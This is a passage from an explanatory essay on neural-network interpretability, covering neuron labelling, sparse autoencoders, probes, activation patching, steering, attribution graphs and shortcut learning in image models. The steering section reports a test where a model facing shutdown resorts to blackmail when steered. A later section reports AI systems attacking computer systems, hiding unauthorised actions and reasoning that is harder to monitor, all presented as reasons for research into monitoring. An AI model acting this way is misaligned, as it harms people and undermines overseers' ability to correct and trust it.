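The most quoted figures in the essay come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

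These percentages depend heavily on how one counts. For example, each pole of the V-shape neuron has one job, so the whole neuron has two. Whether to count weak activations matters even more. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and period steam engines. It is a Titanic neuron if the threshold excludes weak activations. With a lower threshold, it has either one broad job or several, depending on how closely related a person thinks the Titanic and a steam engine are. Cammarata discusses this in a footnote and says he kept a rough number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

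A neuron can also seem to have several unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A given neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down and sometimes with the signs flipped. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about John the Evangelist, yet an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

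Cammarata's colleagues have since tried to replace judgement with measurement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role or one dominant role.

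Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions. Another model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because even the vague label "ships" would separate most Titanic stories from random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

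### The replies

Several well-known researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. That it is a hunch is hard to dispute, since Cammarata himself labels it a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK reports that he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

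According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a label describes what one neuron responds to, while an explanation of the network must also cover how thousands of neurons work together. The clock and pizza networks, for example, have embeddings that look alike, but they add numbers in different ways.

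The number of neurons involved is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for every token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues also excludes an expert that processes every token, which they had left untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

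A 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3 needs about 187,000 neurons per token. If 2–4% of those were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of a larger related model, each token would involve roughly 3,700 to 7,500 unexplained neurons. This estimate is rough because the strongest activations are probably the best understood. Even if nearly all of a network's neurons are readable, there could still be far too many for a person to read.

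None of this directly tests the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to do so. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply, praises the work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods apply to commercial models with secret architectures. The evidence so far suggests that neurons are much more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. The case for superposition as the main reason for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 now looks weak. The mathematics of the pentagon is unaffected, though, and some networks may well use it.

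### Fractured and entangled

Even if every neuron had a clear label, the network could be badly organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as doing arithmetic one way in calculus and another way in physics. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The researchers compare this to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different versions of the same routine into many files. The opposite is a "unified factored" representation, with one mechanism per concept and little interference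 between concepts.

One test of the idea used networks that each produce a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour, so running it for every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel also produces a picture, which lets a person see everything the neuron does.

One group of networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which people chose images they liked and an algorithm made variations on the networks that produced them. The algorithm changed the weights and added neurons and connections, so later generations built on patterns from earlier ones. One lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network to produce the same skull.

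The two networks' outputs matched, but their internal representations looked very different. The evolved network's hidden neurons came close to the unified ideal, while the trained network's were disorganised. Changing individual weights varied meaningful aspects of the picture much better in the evolved networks than in the trained ones. The second network was trained to produce the skull, but the internal organisation of both networks was emergent. Even for the evolved network, the people on Picbreeder chose pictures without seeing the neurons.

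Picbreeder used a different learning rule, let its networks grow, and had no fixed target, and it's not clear which of these differences mattered. Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a single fixed objective is part of the problem, and they don't blame gradient descent itself. A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, so for large models this remains a hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap did find that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. That fits the idea of redundant copies, but the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, which is more orderly than spaghetti code.

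If the hypothesis is right, developers could miss the problem while test results and neuron labels both look good. A developer who found and removed an unwanted rule in a lending model might leave a second version of the rule active elsewhere in the network.

### Directions and curves

In the pentagon, each concept is a direction, and distance along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Many methods for reading and changing networks rely on this assumption. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published by Goodfire, where Cammarata works, argues instead that many concepts are curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. The months of the year, for instance, form a loop in language models.

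Its main demonstration uses a simulated car in a valley. The researchers trained a network to predict the next video frame from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. They then plotted the network's activations for images of the car in different places. The points formed a curve, with neighbouring car positions next to each other. This curve was emergent, since the researchers trained the network only to predict the next frame.

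To check that the network used this string, they fitted a curve to it and moved the activations along the curve. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the images became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place. The straight line leaves the curve, just as a straight line from 12 to 6 on a clock face passes through the centre, where there is no hour.

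The demonstration is convincing for the car, though position is a single smooth quantity in a very simple world. Goodfire also acknowledges that methods based on straight directions work surprisingly well. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions are enough to describe a plane, as in the networks that stored cos(wa) and sin(wa). But the two directions alone don't specify that the activations stay on the circle.

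Leaving out the shape can make a representation much harder to recognise. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder broke the curve into 23 features, and hardly anyone would guess from labels such as 'words beginning with "Hor"' and "the word 'correlation'" that the network was representing rhyme.

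Labels for single neurons could mislead in the same way. Before Cammarata shrank the layer in InceptionV1, ten neurons in that layer detected curves at different angles. Each neuron's function was clear, but someone labelling them one at a time could have missed that together they represented a continuous range of angles.

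## How researchers read and test representations

To find out what a network's activations represent, researchers either look for patterns that correlate with some property of the input, or change the activations and observe how the output changes. The first method, reading, can show that a network holds some information, but showing that the network uses it requires the second, called intervention.

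### Inputs that excite a neuron

In the simplest method, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts or images, sorts them by how strongly they activate one neuron, and looks for what the top examples have in common. For image networks, a program can also adjust an image's pixels to maximize the neuron's activation. A tool of this kind contributed to the misreading of the cat-and-car neuron.

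The top examples show what a neuron responds to most strongly, but they leave out its weaker activations and what the rest of the network does with the signal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a language model, using learned features instead of neurons. Two features had very similar top examples, all about the colour green, and both were active when someone asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features that produce colour codes for computers. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model answer 0000FF, which is blue.

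Anthropic collected ten groups of look-alike features in which only one feature affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature by ranking the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. With only the top examples for each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each candidate promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

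### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled examples, such as headlines that did or didn't make a newspaper's front page, and save the activations from one layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b. The researchers get an accuracy on new examples, and a direction w along which the property varies.

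The usual worry is that the probe has learned to compute the property itself. In the two-pixel edge detector from the first section, a linear probe on the raw pixels can't separate edges from even patches, but a probe with two hidden neurons can, because it can calculate the differences between the pixels. Its success doesn't show that the raw pixels represent edges. A linear probe is enough on the hidden layer's activations, A and B, since 2A + 2B − 0.5 is positive only for the edges. Many researchers prefer linear probes because they can compute less on their own.

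Even a linear probe can memorise, so in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. It should predict the real property much more accurately than the arbitrary labels. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several other remedies and concludes that the field never settled how complex a probe should be.

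An accurate linear probe with a proper control is evidence that the information is available at that layer in a simple form, but it can't show that the network uses it. For example, a probe might recover applicants' ages from a lending model whose decisions don't depend on age. A high score also doesn't show how the representation arose. The researcher trains for the probe's direction by supplying labels, but the network's own representation of the property may well be emergent.

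### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because training finds the entries of its dictionary. For each list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the strength of each entry, the columns of W_dec are the entries' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training lowers the average of

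‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, penalises using many entries at once.

The pentagon from the previous section, which stores five features in two neurons, works as a small example. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the neurons' activations are (1.31, 0.95). Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five correct arrows. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each arrow and subtracts 0.31, which gives 1.00, 1.00, −0.81, −1.93 and −0.81. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zeros, leaving z = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Adding arrows 1 and 2 recovers the original activations, (1.31, 0.95), so the error is zero and the loss is 2λ.

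But a dictionary with the wrong arrows can have a lower loss. A single arrow halfway between 1 and 2, at a strength of 1.62, reproduces the same activations with a loss of only 1.62λ. If features 1 and 2 usually occur together, training can lower the loss by merging them into one entry. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the entries are the network's own features. What researchers find also depends partly on the dictionary size and penalty they choose.

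Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with made-up data whose true features they knew. They built each list of 100 activations by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four autoencoder designs a dictionary of the right size and the right target number of active entries. When all the features were equally common, three designs reconstructed about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for every input, found 99.9%.

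Real features differ widely in how often they occur. When the made-up features did too, all four designs reconstructed 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Fitting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes the test hard, although TopK's success in the easier version shows that it wasn't impossible. The bias towards common features is more worrying, because someone investigating an unusual decision may need to find a rare feature.

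### Descriptions written by language models

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries is too big for people to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions. In Korznikov and colleagues' method, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate an entry and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A separate copy of the model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

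To test how informative a good score is, the researchers deliberately limited what some autoencoders could learn. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which passages activated each entry. In a milder version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They trained all of these autoencoders, each with 73,728 entries, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model.

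The mildly restricted version scored 0.88 for its descriptions, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7. When the researchers used the single best entry to detect a concept such as a text's language, frozen and trained directions both scored 0.70 in one comparison. The versions differed more in reconstruction and in causal editing, a test of how well swapping entries changes one fact without changing related ones.

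| | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but their most striking comparisons use the least random version. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions barely overlap, this leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

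The problem with descriptions goes beyond autoencoders with frozen parts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate a trained language model from one with random weights. A high score is evidence that a description roughly predicts when an entry is active, but not that training put a concept there. Newer work includes better controls. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions and used four separate tests for their descriptions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests benchmarks on 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, some deliberately scrambled ones, and one that is correct by construction, so the benchmarks' scores have a known top and bottom.

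### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

If sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts, they should make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained some probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on a small number of autoencoder entries.

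They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary kinds of probe on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, the practitioner picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and gave up to half the examples the wrong label. Autoencoder probes showed no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. Ordinary linear probes also did better than autoencoder probes when the test data differed from the training data, for instance when the text was in another language.

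This is strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect a concept that someone can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them to search for concepts nobody has thought of, because there are no labels to train a probe on. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested some such uses, including spotting mislabelled data, and got similar results with simpler methods. They don't rule out other uses, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoder features helped people find a bias in a classifier and remove it.

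### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching is the basic method for testing whether a network uses a representation. It needs two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "Paris is in" and "Tokyo is in":

1. Run the model on the Tokyo prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt, which it would normally continue with "France".
3. At one layer, replace the residual stream at the word "Paris" with the saved one from "Tokyo".
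4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the probabilities of "France" and "Japan".

If the model now answers "Japan", the vector at that place carried information that later layers use to name the country. Repeating the swap for every word at every layer shows which vectors carry that information.

The edge detector outputs −0.5 for an even grey patch and 0.9 for an edge with the brighter pixel on the left. Copying neuron A's activation of 0.7 from the edge run into the grey run raises the output to 0.9, which accounts for the whole difference. Copying neuron B's activation changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. When the brighter pixel is on the right, however, B accounts for the whole difference and A for none of it. A patching result therefore applies only to the pairs of inputs that the researcher tried, and testing only the first pair would miss B's role in detecting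 edges.

Swapping the whole vector also brings along everything else the model represents about Tokyo. The causal editing test swaps only some autoencoder entries, which a second round of training selects, and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

A swap can fail to change the answer even though the representation matters, because other parts of the network do the same job. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that this is common. A swap can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, which may switch on an otherwise dormant pathway. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that critics have argued that explanations based on such pathways misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that the explanations still let people predict and control what the model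 does. Both can be right, but being able to predict and control a model is not enough to explain why it made a particular decision.

### Pushing along a direction

Researchers use steering to test what a direction in activation space does. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations, so that h becomes h + αd, and compare the model's outputs with and without the addition. The direction may come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Steering is also a way to control models.

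Anthropic tested several features of Claude Haiku 4.5 that all seemed to be about desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. When researchers pushed the model along one of the features, it resorted to blackmail, but pushing it along the others did not have this effect. The feature that led to blackmail connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

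So amplifying this feature can cause blackmail, but that doesn't show whether the feature is the cause when a model blackmails someone without any push. Suppressing a feature that is already active, as in the test with the colour of grass, gives better evidence on that. Strong pushes can also garble the output, as straight-line moves did in the car simulation, so a bad result may reflect the push more than the concept.

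### Attribution graphs

Patching and steering test one place in the network at a time. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), feature analysis describes activations in isolation, whereas a circuit describes how components interact across layers to produce a behaviour. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to draw the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt.

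The graph describes a replacement model, in which researchers swap parts of the original model for transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes building a replacement model for all of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The neuron layers need one kind of transcoder and attention needs two others. The transcoders that compute where attention goes have about 10 to 20 active features per token. Researchers then run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The features are the points of the graph, and the contributions are the lines between them.

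Transcoders don't reproduce a layer's output exactly, so the method adds an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's. Suppose a layer raises the score for "Japan" by 1.0, and two active features account for 0.5 and 0.3 of that. The error term supplies the other 0.2. The replacement model then gives the same answer as the original on this prompt, but a fifth of the layer's contribution has no label and no traceable cause. If four layers in a row each left a fifth unexplained, only about 41% of the influence passing through them would run entirely through labelled features.

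The features may also be misleading where the error is small, since a transcoder can compute the right output in a different way from the original layer. Anthropic studied this failure in a toy model in 2025. The usual method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words, though Anthropic has since extended the graphs to cover that step. A graph is therefore best treated as a set of hypotheses about how the model produced one answer, which researchers should check by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

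A single description that holds for every prompt, as a program's source code does, would be more useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why one is hard to get from the weights. Even with a perfect list of features, they have to share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so some have strong connections that serve no purpose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they link were never active together. Someone who read only the weights could mistake those connections for part of the mechanism.

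### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues examined whether a circuit that passes every test is the only one that would, using networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

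The researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 different ways.

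The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same recipe in different neurons counts as a different explanation. The basic result still holds, since the two recipes differ and both passed. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may not be a good guide to language models, but they think it is up to others to show that the problem goes away in larger models. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the circuit researchers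 found changed markedly when they paraphrased the prompts or swapped in equivalent examples.

A pragmatic reply is that explanations needn't be unique if they predict what the network will do and help people change it. Classical mechanics, for example, has more than one formulation, and engineers use it successfully. That standard is reasonable for fixing a model, but much less satisfactory for telling somebody the reason for a decision. Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing an explanation in several different ways. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition is convincing largely because it passed several different kinds of test.

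### Maps that fit anything

Researchers often guess what algorithm a network uses and then test whether the network implements it. The theory behind this, causal abstraction, requires that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect. Sutter and colleagues give an example in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver was named first or second and then output the other name. To test for this algorithm, researchers use a map to transform the model's activations into a form where certain numbers are supposed to hold that record. They replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, reverse the transformation, and check whether the model gives the name that the algorithm would give if its record were replaced in the same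 way.

The map is usually linear, but the theory doesn't require it to be. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. Because the whole input is still present, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's intermediate steps and arrange the activations to match them. Overly powerful probes have the same problem, and using interventions doesn't remove it.

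It also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, and reached 100% agreement with the algorithm. With the most flexible maps, a model with 410 million weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of its training. With linear maps, it came close only once it was fully trained, so the test's ability to distinguish trained models from untrained ones depends heavily on the restriction to linear maps.

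One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, and a map that depends on every detail of a network might be impossible to learn or might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, but the maps they trained worked on held-out examples. A better defence is to keep the linear restriction and argue that it suits real models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do contain such variables. The loop of months is consistent with this because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the loop.

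For now, a match through a linear map is meaningful evidence if the same map fails on a network with random weights. A match through a very flexible map is weak evidence without that control.

### Nearer-term questions

Anthropic's interpretability team aimed for a long time to understand models' mechanisms completely, by breaking them into readable parts and explaining how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that this is no longer the team's main focus. Over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of detail.

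One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If people can't rely on what a model writes, they need to inspect its activations. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing at the time and why it acted as it did.

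*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier. The change fits the evidence on reliability fairly well. An investigator who suspects that a model represented its action as breaking a rule can train a probe for that, check it against controls, and suppress the direction the probe finds to see whether the behaviour changes. None of these steps requires a complete or unique circuit. Tools that read out concepts from the middle layers serve the same purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that they improved one such tool, the Jacobian lens.

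Some researchers have not scaled back their goals. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on reading weights in August 2026, and Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared.

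## What networks learn from images

A trained image network usually detects edges and colours in its first layer, curves and textures in the next few, and parts and whole objects in the last ones. The architecture makes this order likely, but training produces the detectors.

### From edges to objects

In a convolutional network, a detector is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Suppose part of a grey photograph is bright on the left and dark on the right:

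```
Pixels                        Filter
0.9  0.9  0.2  0.2  0.2       1   0  −1
0.9  0.9  0.2  0.2  0.2       1   0  −1
0.9  0.9  0.2  0.2  0.2       1   0  −1
```

The network lays the filter over the first three columns, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds the nine results. Each of the three rows contributes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the total is 2.1. The total is again 2.1 one step to the right, and 0 one step further, where every pixel is 0.2. These totals are the activations of three neurons that share the same nine weights. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the activations become 0, 2.1 and 2.1.

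A horizontal edge gives 0, because the left and right columns are identical. An edge that is brighter on the right gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0, so detecting either kind of edge requires another filter. In a colour photograph, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the filter needs 27 weights. A filter with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue gives 0 for all shades of grey and responds to reddish areas.

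Developers chose the weights in this example filter. AlexNet's developers gave its first layer 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, but training set all 34,848 of the filters' weights. The edge and colour filters emerged from that training, though developers chose to use the same weights at every position in the image.

The next layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first. A neuron there can detect part of a circle by adding the responses to an upright edge, a slanted edge just below it and a flatter one below that. If every filter is three pixels wide, a neuron in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 × 5 and one in the third on 7 × 7. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, so the area grows faster. A first-layer neuron can't detect a bicycle wheel 100 pixels across, because it depends on too few pixels. The architecture therefore ensures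 that detectors for large patterns are in later layers, but it doesn't determine whether any of them will detect wheels.

### Matching neurons to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how many neurons match things that people have names for. They combined several collections of labelled photographs, most with every pixel assigned to an object, part, material or colour, which gave them nearly 1,200 concepts. For each filter, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the photographs, and marked the areas above that level. They then scored the match with each concept:

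score = area that is in both / area that is in either

If a filter marks 200 pixels, lamps cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the score is 100/400 = 0.25. A filter counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a lenient test, since two areas of equal size pass if they share just over 8% of each. The researchers report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them. They also asked people to check the labels. Among neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection had few concepts simple enough to fit.

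Bau and colleagues compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained to name the objects in ImageNet and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. In both, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while detectors for objects and their parts were more common in the fifth. The network trained on scenes had more object detectors than the one trained on objects. An earlier study of a scene network had found a neuron that responded to table lamps, though the network's training labels named only the type of place.

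The network was trained to recognize scene categories, and the lamp detector emerged without being a training target, presumably because lamps help distinguish living rooms from coasts. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, and the researchers saw no sign that these detectors had started out as texture detectors.

They also tested whether neurons are easier to label than other directions in a layer. They rotated the activations of the fifth layer at random, which loses no information because a later layer can undo the rotation. The number of different concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. This fits Cammarata's later view that neurons are the natural units of a network. Engineering choices also affected how readable the neurons were, as they did in his repaired InceptionV1. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during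 training, made the scene network slightly more accurate but left it with far fewer detectors.

### Texture and shape

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) can rely more on texture than on shape to classify images, although the part and object detectors in their late layers suggest that they recognise a cat by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into the same 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9% and the widely used ResNet-50 only 22.1%.

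The preference for texture seems to come mainly from the training data. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels still included the right label in its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. On these images, the small-patch network's accuracy on the same measure was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%, and its preference for shape in the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. The preference for texture had emerged without anyone aiming for it, but the researchers deliberately produced the preference for shape by changing the data.

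*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suggests that "texture bias" was too simple a description. Burgert and colleagues point out that the textures in the mixed images contained fragments of outlines and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had also answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' shapes. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time, either by smoothing away fine texture or by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a finer one also breaks up local shapes such as ears.

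| Share of normal accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The researchers conclude that the older networks relied mostly on local shape. Their comparison between cues is not quite fair, though, because by their own measures this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling in a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. The two ResNet-50s provide better evidence because they have the same architecture but were trained differently. The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy retained after the finer shuffle. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, came closest to people.

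The cues a network uses also depend on its training data. ResNet-50 relied much more on texture when it was trained on aerial and satellite photographs, and more on colour for most of the medical collections.

### Hospital cues in X-rays

Relying on texture does little harm if texture reliably identifies the object. But some networks rely on a cue that predicts the right answer only in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

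In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

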